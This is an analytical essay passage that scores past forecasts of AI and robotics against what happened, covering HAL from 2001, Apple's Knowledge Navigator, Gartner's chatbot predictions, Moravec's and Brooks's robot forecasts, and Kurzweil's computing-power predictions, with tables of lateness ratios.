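The film is a weak forecast. Stork (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection of essays by specialists, notes that Clarke preferred the word "visions" to "predictions". According to Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, a magazine article, Clarke and Kubrick made HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could plausibly be in 2001. HAL therefore represents the optimistic end of their expectations rather than what they thought had an even chance of existing by 2001. Kubrick insisted on the lip-reading scene for dramatic effect, even though Clarke thought computers would never have that ability.

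### HAL's abilities, one at a time

The ratios below are based on the period from 1968 to 2001, the year of the voyage. This is the most generous choice, because HAL says in the film that it started in January 1992, and Clarke's novel gives the date as 1997. Counting to 1992 would raise the ratio for conversation from 1.6 to 2.25.

| Ability | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a good amateur at chess | 1979 | 0.33 |
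| Beating anyone at chess | 1997 | 0.88 |
| Planning a spacecraft's operations | 1999, briefly | 0.94 |
| Recognising continuous speech | 1997, or 2016 for human accuracy | 0.88 or 1.5 |
| Speaking in a natural voice | 2017, for single sentences | 1.5 |
| Reading lips | 2016, better than a professional but with many errors | 1.5, or above 1.7 |
| Conversing on almost any subject | 2022 | 1.6 |
| Describing whatever it sees | 2023 | 1.7 |
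| Running a ship alone on a long mission | unfulfilled | above 1.7 |

The film correctly predicted that computers would beat people at chess, but not how they would play. HAL's opponent is only an astronaut, whom Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, guesses in *HAL's Legacy* to be of expert strength, a level that a program reached in 1979. Campbell also noticed that HAL plays like a person. Early in the game it makes a slightly inferior move that sets a trap, whereas Deep Blue chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would always find the best reply, which left no reason to gamble. HAL's style is partly explained by Kubrick copying the position from an old game between two people in Hamburg, but Campbell believes that most AI researchers of the 1960s also expected programs to play this way.

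Planning was also achieved early, if the term is read narrowly. In May 1999 a NASA program called Remote Agent planned and carried out operations aboard the probe Deep Space 1. But the experiment lasted only days, and a software fault interrupted it, whereas HAL was supposed to look after a ship and its crew for many months.

Natural-sounding speech took longer. Clarke had doubted that computers would achieve it by 2001, and Stork thought a convincing voice would require a machine that understood its own words. Reading a sentence aloud convincingly turned out not to require that understanding. In December 2017, Google researchers reported that listeners rated their synthetic voice at 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.58 for recordings of a person. In 2025, voice systems still couldn't keep up a humanlike rhythm and tone through a whole conversation.

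How accurate HAL's lip-reading was as a prediction depends heavily on the standard used. In the film, HAL follows a private conversation through a window without any apparent mistakes. In 2016, researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind built a program that read the lips of speakers on BBC television better than a professional lip-reader, but it got about half the words wrong. By 2023 the best programs misread fewer than one word in five on recorded talks, still well short of HAL's performance.

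HAL also tells the astronaut Dave Bowman that he seems upset. In the 2010s, companies sold software meant to recognise emotions from faces, but a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what a person feels. There is therefore no agreed date by which machines could read emotions. Kubrick, quoted by Abrams, described HAL in 1966 as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure", but this can't be scored because nobody has a test for whether a machine is conscious or has feelings.

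### What specialists predicted on HAL's birthday

In January 1997, the month HAL begins work in Clarke's novel, the specialists in Stork's book compared HAL with real computers. Stork correctly wrote that there was "no chance" of a machine like HAL by 2001. He concluded that computers had matched or surpassed HAL at narrow, easily specified tasks but fell far short in language and common sense. His list of successes was too generous because it included speech and planning, although the same chapter describes natural-sounding speech as unsolved and existing planning programs as not particularly good.

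Garfinkel interviewed several of the same people and extracted dates.

| Forecast of January 1997 | Predicted year | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet Baker and Ray Kurzweil: dictation without pauses on sale | 1999–2000 | 1997 | below 0.5 |
| Garfinkel: speech recognition as good as HAL's | 2001 | 2016 | 4.75 |
| Doug Lenat: the program Cyc learns by itself | 2001 | unfulfilled | above 7.2 |
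| Garfinkel: real understanding of language | 2007–2027 | 2022, if ChatGPT counts | right |

Baker's company, Dragon Systems, fulfilled the first forecast within months, so she presumably knew how close it was. Lenat also headed the project whose progress he was predicting, but he had been too optimistic before. In 1983 he expected Cyc to be able to learn English unsupervised after ten years.

Cyc was an attempt to give computers common sense. Lenat's staff typed in facts such as "Once you are dead, you stay dead", so that the program could settle questions that grammar leaves open. Given "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich", it inferred that the planes were flying, but if "planes" was replaced with "mountains", it inferred that Fred was flying. Lenat believed that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading and conversation. Around 2001 he told IT World Canada that speech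 recognition had barely improved in thirty years because computers lacked common-sense knowledge.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could type in all the knowledge HAL would need. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), a chapter reprinted by MIT Press, he estimated that writing it by hand would take hundreds of "person-centuries". He concluded that the only practical way was "years of embodied learning", and backed Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was meant to have something like a childhood. Kurzweil favoured a third method, scanning a human brain and copying it.

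None of the three methods produced ChatGPT, which learned from text. Lenat was right that a computer could learn a great deal by reading, but he thought it would need his facts first. Stephen Wolfram came closer in his chapter. He suggested that simple elements following simple rules might together produce thought, but this was too general for an engineer to build from.

The specialists were too cautious about narrower tasks. Campbell wrote that strong players would "always have a chance" against machines that could not reason, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match four months later. Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene would be one of the last mental tasks computers did well. In 2023, less than a year after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI gave its users a version that could describe most photographs.

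### Apple's Knowledge Navigator

Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator video shows a professor talking to a tablet computer. Apple staff made it for a speech by the chief executive, John Sculley, to an education conference, according to The Register (2011). The assistant appears on the screen as a man in a bow tie. He reports the professor's messages and appointments, finds a paper the professor half remembers, and helps the professor share documents with a colleague on a video call. He also gathers articles about deforestation in the Amazon and runs climate simulations.

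The video became famous again in October 2011, when Apple launched Siri. Techdirt's *Did Apple Spill The Beans On Its New Voice Assistant Product* (2011) quotes the writer Andy Baio, who had dated the scene to 16 September 2011. The professor's calendar shows 16 September, and he asks for a 2006 paper that he remembers as "about five years" old. Gizmodo (2011) wrote that Apple's prediction was off by only 18 days.

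That precision is misleading. "About five years" fits 2010 or 2012 as well as 2011, and the day of the month was only a background detail. As with HAL, the date was part of a story, and Apple was not committing itself to it. Dubberly, whose team at Apple worked on the video, says that such films were meant to start a discussion about what computers should be like, and also served as "a sort of management tool" by suggesting that the company had a vision.

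Taken as a forecast anyway, the video was most accurate about equipment. Apple released the iPad and its video-calling service, FaceTime, in 2010, which gives a ratio of 0.96. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From 1987 to 2011 Apple's Prototype Prediction Is Eerily Prescient* (2011) argues that real technology had overtaken the video, since the professor has no mobile phone. Siri could set reminders and answer simple questions, so a scorer who requires only a voice assistant can give the video a perfect 1.

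But Siri could not do the professor's research, which takes up much of the video, because it could not read journals or judge which articles mattered to a lecture. The first widely available programs to do this reasonably well came around 2025, when OpenAI released its deep research tool, which searches for several minutes and then writes a report. The personal agents of 2026 come closest to the whole assistant in the video. Either date gives a ratio of 1.6, nearly the same as HAL's for conversation.

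The resemblance to Siri was not entirely coincidence. MacRumors' *Siri Acquisition Brings Apple Much Closer to the 'Knowledge Navigator' Concept* (2010) reports that Tom Gruber, chief technology officer of the company that created Siri, showed the video in a talk and called it a "brilliant piece of vision work". HAL also inspired engineers. Stork took up computer lip-reading because of the film, and Wolfram's *Learning about the Future from 2001* (2018) describes how he put a small tribute to HAL in the error message of his question-answering service, Wolfram|Alpha. A film or video that helps people decide what to build deserves some credit for influence, but its likeness to what they build is weaker evidence of foresight.

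### The chatbots of 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "bots are the new apps". The following month Facebook opened its Messenger service to companies' chatbots. The idea was that people would message a shop's or airline's bot instead of downloading its app. The argument relied on people's existing habits, and Virji quotes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that messaging was one of the few things people did more than social networking.

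Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, made its best-known forecast about chatbots in October 2016. It said that by 2020 people would on average have "more conversations with bots than with their spouse", as TechCentral.ie worded it in *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. By June 2017 the accounting firm KPMG was repeating the forecast in a commercial, as Lighter (2017) noted on a linguists' mailing list in *Future of conversation*.

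Nobody seems to have tested the forecast. A fair test would ask a sample of married people to keep a diary and count both kinds of conversation. The forecast was almost certainly wrong in 2020, when many people rarely spoke to a bot, and probably still wrong in mid-2025. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day came to only one for every three people on Earth, and a conversation usually takes several. Other chatbots would have to be many times as popular as ChatGPT for the forecast to be right. The ratio was therefore above 2.2 by then.

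Two months later Gartner (2016) predicted that virtual assistants would handle 20 per cent of all interactions with smartphones by 2019. Phone logs could test this if someone defined an interaction. In 2016 the research company dscout found that people used their phones in about 76 separate sessions a day, so even if each session counts as one interaction, the average person would need to use an assistant in about 15 sessions a day for the prediction to come true. In Gartner's own survey, only about 37 per cent of British and American respondents used an assistant at least once a day. Gartner had earlier made a bolder forecast, that conversations with machines would make up 30 per cent of all our interactions with technology by 2018.

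The October 2016 list, as summarised by WRAL TechWire, also included a forecast that 20 per cent of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. A year later Gartner expected more than half of large companies to spend more on bots than on ordinary mobile apps by 2021, according to PCMA, an events-industry association. The second claim could be checked only with a survey of company budgets, but there was no sign of a retreat from apps. The market researcher App Annie counted 218 billion app downloads in 2020, 7 per cent more than the year before.

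| Gartner's forecast | Made | Due | By the due date | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conversations with bots than with a spouse | 2016 | 2020 | almost certainly wrong | probably still wrong in 2025 |
| Assistants handle 20% of smartphone interactions | 2016 | 2019 | almost certainly wrong | no public count |
| Most large companies spend more on bots than on apps | 2017 | 2021 | doubtful | no public count |
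| 25% of customer-service operations use chatbots | 2018 | 2020 | plausible | 54% in a 2022 survey |
| 70% of white-collar workers use conversational programs daily | 2019 | 2022 | very probably wrong | still wrong in the US in 2025 |

The customer-service forecast was the most successful. Gartner (2018) put the starting share at under 2 per cent, so predicting 25 per cent within two years was bold. By early 2022, 54 per cent of respondents to another Gartner survey used some kind of chatbot with customers. The respondents may not be typical, but the forecast was at worst a year or two late. It could come true even if customers disliked the chatbots, because it required only that companies install them.

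The office forecast in Goasduff's *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers* could come true only if people chose to use the programs. In mid-2025, well after ChatGPT had become popular, the polling company Gallup found that only 8 per cent of American employees used AI every day. The share among office workers was higher, but still far below the forecast 70 per cent.

The bots of 2016 disappointed people because most followed scripts or menus and failed when a customer asked for something unexpected. In February 2017 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Messenger bots could handle only about 30 per cent of requests without human help. Facebook's assistant, M, relied on hidden staff, and the company closed it in January 2018. Garfinkel had made a similar complaint in 1997 about a system that answered questions with recorded stories, which he compared to "having a conversation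 with a videodisc player".

### Late, or in another form

Gartner (2017) called chatbots "the face of AI". This was premature in 2017 but a fair description by 2023, so the firm was right about the direction. Its forecasts of people's habits did not allow for the fact that nobody had yet invented a program that could cope with whatever people typed. Gartner's clients could not have made up for this by spending more on scripts.

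Apps didn't disappear when ChatGPT arrived. ChatGPT spread partly as an app, and Apple listed it as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025. That October, OpenAI began letting companies such as Spotify and Booking.com run small apps inside ChatGPT. This is close to what Facebook had wanted, except that customers talk to one general program instead of a separate bot for each company.

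HAL and the Knowledge Navigator's bow-tied assistant each have a fixed personality and serve one crew or household, and HAL's circuits fill a room on the ship. The assistants of 2026 instead run in distant data centres, where copies of the same program serve millions of people at once. Dennett predicted the copying, though he expected the original to learn in a robot. He wrote that once one HAL had learned enough, engineers could duplicate it like a compact disc, in "some number of terabytes". The language model LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes.

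## Robots first: Asimov, Moravec, Brooks and the home robot

Dennett wanted a machine like HAL to learn in a robot because he believed, as many roboticists did by the 1990s, that intelligence has to develop through a body's interaction with the world. Roboticists who held this view also predicted when capable robots would arrive, and in the 2000s governments promised one for every home. Most of the predicted dates were too early. The best forecast of home robots was an earlier one by a novelist.

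### Asimov's clumsy housemaid

In August 1964 The New York Times published an article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov about what visitors might see at a World's Fair in 2014. Asimov thought robots would "neither be common nor very good in 2014". He imagined IBM might exhibit a "large, clumsy, slow-moving" robot housemaid that could tidy, clean and work household appliances. The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014) reprints the passage.

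In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. The forecast has no lateness ratio because it described a state of affairs rather than an event. Predicting that robots would exist was safe, since General Motors had put one to work in a factory in 1961. It was bolder to expect so little of them, because RAND's automation panel predicted in 1964 that robot services, including housework, would be widespread by 1988.

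Asimov's housemaid can't be scored, because he said only that IBM "may" have one, but his description fit the best robots of the time well. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a wheeled, two-armed robot called PR2 to fold towels it had never handled before. It folded all fifty, taking about 25 minutes for each. Scientific American (2014) credited Asimov with predicting "single-duty household robots", but his housemaid was supposed to do many jobs, unlike a Roomba.

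Asimov's reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. At the 1964 fair he saw IBM's computers translate Russian into English, and he asked what might follow in fifty years if machines were already that smart. The ALPAC committee reported two years later that they weren't. Asimov did better than the RAND panel because he allowed fifty years and expected robots to be poor even then.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

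Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his predicted dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement before passing signals to the brain, because a computer could already do the same work. He counted the instructions the computer needed and scaled that number up to the whole brain.

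Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a preview of his book *Robot*, gives the figures. The retina makes about a million detections in each image and handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. So:

retina = 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

brain = 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second

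Moravec usually wrote this as 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second.

The last multiplication is the weakest step, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that every part of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. If we compare neuron counts instead, using Moravec's figures of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the multiplier falls to 1,000 and the answer to a hundredth of his. In the earlier *Mind Children* (1988), he had estimated 10 trillion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he raised this tenfold after deciding that volume was a better guide than neuron count.

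Moravec (1998) found some support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in chess. *Power and Presence* rates Deep Blue's special chips as equal to a computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, the estimate fits. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have found a plausible explanation for several other fractions.

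A personal computer in 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what Moravec estimated was needed to match the brain. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings. Cheap computers would match the brain in about 2017 if power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was then doing, or in 2027 if it doubled every eighteen months. Moravec (1997), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the 2020s, and he later summarised the forecast in *Robot* as a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

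This forecast did well. In 2020 the chip maker Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that could do more than 100 trillion operations per second, at the low precision that neural networks use. A complete computer cost more, but not much more than $1,000 in 1998 money. For a forecast made in 1998 for 2030, that gives a ratio of about 0.7. If only an ordinary processor's instructions count, the forecast hasn't come true yet. *Mind Children* had also predicted a $10 million supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. By 2004, Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million, which again gives a ratio of about 0.7.

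### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec expected robots to improve along with the hardware, in roughly the order in which animals evolved. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave each generation a decade, and *Robot* later dated each generation to the end of its decade.

First-generation robots would follow fixed programs, but could run many of them. They would clean bathrooms, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. If one kept banging its elbow while chopping beef, its owner would have to move it or "beg the software manufacturer for a fix". A second-generation robot would register each bang as a kind of pain and gradually learn to use its other hand. The third generation would simulate cooking the meal many times before starting, and the fourth would add humanlike reasoning. The computing power figures in the table come from *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec,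 2000).

| Generation | MIPS | Decade | By December 2026 | Ratio from 1991 | Ratio from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard: almost any simple chore | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | unfulfilled | above 1.8 | above 2.3 |
| Mouse: learns from success and failure | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | unfulfilled | above 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| Monkey: rehearses in simulation | 5 million | 2020–2030 | not due until 2030 | – | – |
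| Human: reasons | 100 million | 2030–2040 | not due until 2040 | – | – |

A lenient scorer could date the lizard generation to 2025, when Physical Intelligence's robots tidied unfamiliar kitchens, but the ratio would still be 1.8. Those robots had learned from examples, unlike Moravec's lizard, which could do only what a programmer had specified.

The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec predicted. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, which is how he expected monkey-level robots to learn. Language models could reason about everyday situations by the early 2020s. But in 2026 nobody sold a robot that could reliably do the chores he expected of lizard-level robots. Robots did not lack computing power by his measure. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a computer for robots that could do about 2,000 trillion very low-precision operations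 per second, twenty times his figure for a human brain. Either the brain does far more computation than he estimated, or robots mainly lacked something else.

Moravec's forecast of the robot vacuum cleaner was much better. *Universal Robots* (Moravec, 1998) describes a home vacuum cleaner "of the near future" that would map its surroundings in three dimensions, recharge itself and empty its own dust. Four years later, iRobot, which Rodney Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba. The first model used no map and changed direction when it met an obstacle. iRobot added camera mapping in 2015 and, in 2018, a dock that emptied the dust.

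He wrongly expected robot vacuum cleaners to pay for better cleaning robots with arms, and these to lead to universal robots "perhaps by 2010". Simple disc-shaped models that bump around a room were good enough to sell by the million, so their makers had little reason to solve the harder problems. A robot vacuum cleaner with a small arm for picking up socks did not go on sale until 2025.

### Moravec's paradox

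Moravec is best known for observing that reasoning is easier to program than seeing and handling objects, which should have made him cautious in his predictions. In the early 1970s, researchers connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. The programs reasoned roughly as well as first-year university students but took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the best robot available for moving the pieces was "a complex and unreliable machine."

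Moravec concluded that, in an absolute sense, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived. Michie had made much the same point about hands and stairs in 1973, but the idea became known as Moravec's paradox.

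Moravec still expected capable robots soon because he thought he had measured how far computers lagged behind people. In 1991, he estimated that computers were a million times less capable than people at perception and movement. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so at that rate the gap would close in forty years.

Moravec also had an explanation for the decades of failure. From about 1960 to 1990, the computers that AI researchers used stayed at around 1 MIPS, roughly an insect's level, because budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. He argued that robots had made little progress because their computers had not become more powerful. When those computers reached 10 and then 100 MIPS in the 1990s, robots began to map office corridors and drive long distances on roads, which fits his explanation.

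Moravec even counted as a pessimist among his colleagues. In the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec replied that the field needed about a million times more computing power, which was closer to the truth. But he also argued that copying evolution's small steps "demands no great theories or insights". Evolution shows that a path of small steps exists, but engineers still have to find each step.

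Moravec knew how long robots took to become reliable. Customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot, and he thought a robot had to go at least six months without a mistake. A calculation about computing power doesn't account for the years it takes to make a robot this reliable. At the end of the 1990s, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, a decade later than he had predicted in *The Universal Robot*.

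### The argument that intelligence needs a body

Moravec's paradox is a claim about what is difficult for machines. Several philosophers and scientists made the stronger claim that a machine without a body could never be intelligent.

Brooks's *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* describes a 1948 paper in which Turing said that building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels was probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. Turing suggested starting instead with games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of these, but feared that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

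Dreyfus turned this worry into an argument in his 1967 article *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*. He held that people recognise things by being ready to deal with them. To recognise silk by touch, for example, a person has to move their hand over it in the right way. The body expects a whole pattern before it has the details, and it can carry a skill from one limb to another, as when someone who writes with a pen writes on a blackboard with the whole arm. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do this because it has to build up the whole from separate facts.

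The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, and the learner would never find out what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words directly to the senses. A machine that can recognize horses and stripes by sight can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

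In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must get its knowledge through sensors and express its goals in physical action. "Typed input and output are no longer of interest," he wrote. He argued partly from the history of life. By his dates, single-celled life appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because moving and sensing took so long to evolve, Brooks inferred that language and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

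Brooks's robots had no central plan. The first, Allen, had one layer of programming that kept it from hitting things, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Each layer ran without information about what the others were for, and together they produced behaviour that looked purposeful. Brooks considered the objection that evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his, but he accepted that his own hypothesis would have to be tested against evidence.

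### Cog

After his insect-like robots, Brooks soon tried to build a humanlike one. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a humanoid robot that would learn to think by building on its bodily experience. MIT named it Cog. The plan ran from September 1993 to September 1997, starting with eye movements, moving on to reaching, grasping and recognising faces, and ending with "proto language" and the use of symbols. Brooks and Stein remarked in passing that HAL, perhaps the most human of all imagined robots, had no body.

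Descriptions of Cog's goal varied widely. "We're building a human being," Brooks said in Times Higher Education's *He saw that it was good*. *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995), by a member of the team, set the target at a child of at least six months. India Environment Portal's later report, *Little brother's tale*, put it at a two-year-old. When MIT News pressed Brooks about a humanlike robot such as the one in *Star Trek*, he said it "probably won't happen in my lifetime". The project's proposal was also modest, stating that the main benefits would lie in "the striving, rather than in the constructed artifact".

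*Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005) reports that by 2003 Cog could imitate a person's arm movements, grasp with simple hands, and find an object's edges by pushing it and seeing which parts moved together. It also learned to predict which way an object would roll when tapped. A smaller related robot, the expressive head Kismet, could tell from tone of voice whether someone was praising, forbidding or soothing it, and took turns with people in a babbling imitation of conversation.

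In 2001–2002 the team also reported that Kismet had "proto-linguistic" abilities, such as attaching vocal labels to concepts. If this meets the plan's goal of proto-language by 1997, the ratio is between 2 and 2.3. Neither robot came close to a two-year-old's speech, and MIT retired Cog soon afterwards. Bottom-up progress was slow even for much simpler animals. In 2018 Brooks conceded that researchers in his tradition still could not simulate much of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

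### What language models show

The clearest counterexample to the theory is LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had no sensors or limbs and which Meta trained on text alone. Among Jones and Bergen's online participants, it passed for the human at least as often as real people did. Fluent language therefore does not require a body, and Brooks was wrong to expect that language would follow from moving and sensing and could be left until machines could do both. The fact that evolution produced these abilities in that order doesn't show that engineers have to.

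Text also turned out to contain more information about the physical world than Harnad's dictionary suggests. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way text-trained models arrange colour words partly matches the way people perceive the colours. The models learn each word from millions of sentences written for different purposes, rather than from a single dictionary definition.

Defenders of embodiment can answer that people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. On this view, a model gets its grounding from those people, much as a blind person can learn from others that a ripe tomato is red. This is a reasonable account of why the training works, but the forecasts were still wrong, because a company can now use the world's text without first building a robot that learns from physical experience as a child does.

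Another reply is that fluent programs still don't understand what they write. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When a bear attacks an islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered bears or sticks. Language models now answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller could object that the models have read plenty about bears, but the dispute would then be about what "understanding" means, and no dated forecast depends on that.

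In 1991, Harnad argued that a machine would probably need a robot's abilities to pass even the typed Turing test. His position is harder to dismiss because the test he had in mind could last a lifetime. Results from games that last only minutes are evidence against it, but they don't settle the matter.

The defenders' strongest case is physical skill. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that billions of dollars of training will not make current humanoids dexterous. Human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors, and nobody has collected touch recordings comparable to the text and images that other AI systems learned from. This difference in data explains fairly well why machines learned to converse first, since people had been writing down what they said for thousands of years.

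Neither Moravec nor Brooks expected much from neural networks, which later made the biggest difference to language technology and robotics. Moravec listed them in 1991 among the "fads" of the 1980s. In a magazine column, *AI: great expectations* (1988), Brooks wrote that they rarely achieved anything outside a computer simulation. As an example of inflated hopes, he cited the automatic stenographers and translators that the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley had imagined in 1949. Commenting on the column 37 years later, Brooks agreed that both now existed, but still thought Berkeley could not have known when they would arrive.

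### A robot in every home

In the 2000s the promises came from governments and companies. The New York Times reported in April 2006 that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication expected robots in every household between 2015 and 2020. The manager of the ministry's robot project had a personal goal of 2010. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, wrote in *A Robot in Every Home* (Scientific American, January 2007) that the same ministry "hopes to put a robot in every home there by 2013".

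The Japanese government made a less direct prediction in its 2007 plan *Innovation 25*, which described the daily life of an imaginary family in 2025 whose household included a helpful robot. Like HAL's launch date, this was part of a story, though a government plan is somewhat more of a commitment than a film. Gates also repeated a forecast by the Japanese Robot Association that personal robots would be a $50 billion industry by 2025.

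The table counts from 2006, except for *Innovation 25*.

| Forecast | Due | By December 2026 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, in The New York Times: a robot in every household | 2015–2020 | unfulfilled | above 1.4 |
| South Korea, according to Gates: a robot in every home | 2013 | unfulfilled | above 2.8 |
| *Innovation 25*: a family with a household robot | 2025 | unfulfilled | above 1.05 |
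| Japanese Robot Association: $50 billion a year | 2025 | almost certainly missed | above 1.05 |

Even if robot vacuum cleaners count as home robots, the Korean forecasts were wrong, because many homes still had none. The Japanese market forecast was also wrong under this generous definition. The research firm IDC estimated worldwide sales of robot vacuum cleaners in 2024 at about $9 billion, and no other home robot sold nearly as well.

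Gates gave no date, and he committed himself to little by writing that he could envision robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". He was right that most would look nothing like people. He compared robotics to the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when every company started from scratch because there were no common standards, and offered Microsoft's new robotics software as a remedy. Researchers later shared their software mostly through a free system from Willow Garage, the company that built PR2. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014. Sharing code saved laboratories years of work, but none of them had a program that could empty a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home.

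## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose companies developed reading machines for blind people and speech recognition software. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil 1998) made hundreds of predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including talking assistants, simulated companions and household robots. Scorers have rated his list for 2009 from 30 to 94 per cent right, and one stricter count of a different list came to 7 per cent. The book appeared in the last days of 1998, so the ratios below use 1999 as the starting year.

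### From computing power to ability

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) calls his method the "law of accelerating returns". According to this law, the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially, and the rate of growth itself rises. Any one kind of hardware eventually stops improving, but engineers then look harder for a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil draws one smooth curve through all these technologies, back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census.

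To get from this curve to intelligent machines, he needed a figure for the brain. He gives the calculation in his half of *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the published arguments for a bet:

brain = 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 operations per second = 20 million billion operations per second

That is 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputers to reach it by 2009 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2019.

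Kurzweil's hardware forecasts for 2009 were good. IBM's Sequoia reached the speed he predicted for supercomputers in 2012, three years late (a ratio of 1.3). He also predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would do about a trillion calculations per second by 2009, and by then one with a good graphics card could do so.

The forecast for 2019 required a much bigger jump. A $1,000 computer would have to become 20,000 times as powerful in ten years. Doubling every year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2010 for information technology in general, would make it only about 1,000 times as powerful, so the forecast depended on growth speeding up, which did not happen. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, found that an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 was about 1,000 times too slow. A graphics card would have been a fairer choice, but at the precision then usual for neural networks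 it would still have been at least 100 times too slow. In 2025 a $2,000 card, about $1,000 in 1999 money, reached roughly a sixth of the target at very low precision. The ratio is therefore above 1.35.

Dan Luu, the engineer who produced the 7 per cent score, attributes it to Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating from the shape of a curve without asking what caused it. Semiconductor engineers at the time already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu recalls that lecturers taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil also rounded figures in his own favour. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year" of life expectancy every year, and would gain more than a year annually within a decade. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

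Kurzweil recognised that computing power alone would give only "extremely fast calculators", so he also needed a forecast for software. He expected scientists to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book argues that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, that databases of scans grow about as fast, and that working models of the brain follow soon after. From this he concluded that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

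The last step in that argument is an assumption. The number of scans can grow exponentially while understanding grows slowly, because more detailed scans don't explain what each part does. In 2010 Kurzweil cited Blue Brain, a Swiss project that expected to simulate a human-scale neocortex by 2018 but didn't succeed.

Machines learned to converse before a $1,000 computer matched Kurzweil's figure for the brain's computing power, and without anyone copying a brain. Cheaper computing still mattered a great deal, because companies trained these programs on thousands of processors at once. But Kurzweil could not tell from his curve how much computing conversation would need or which method would work.

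### Ten predictions about humanlike agents

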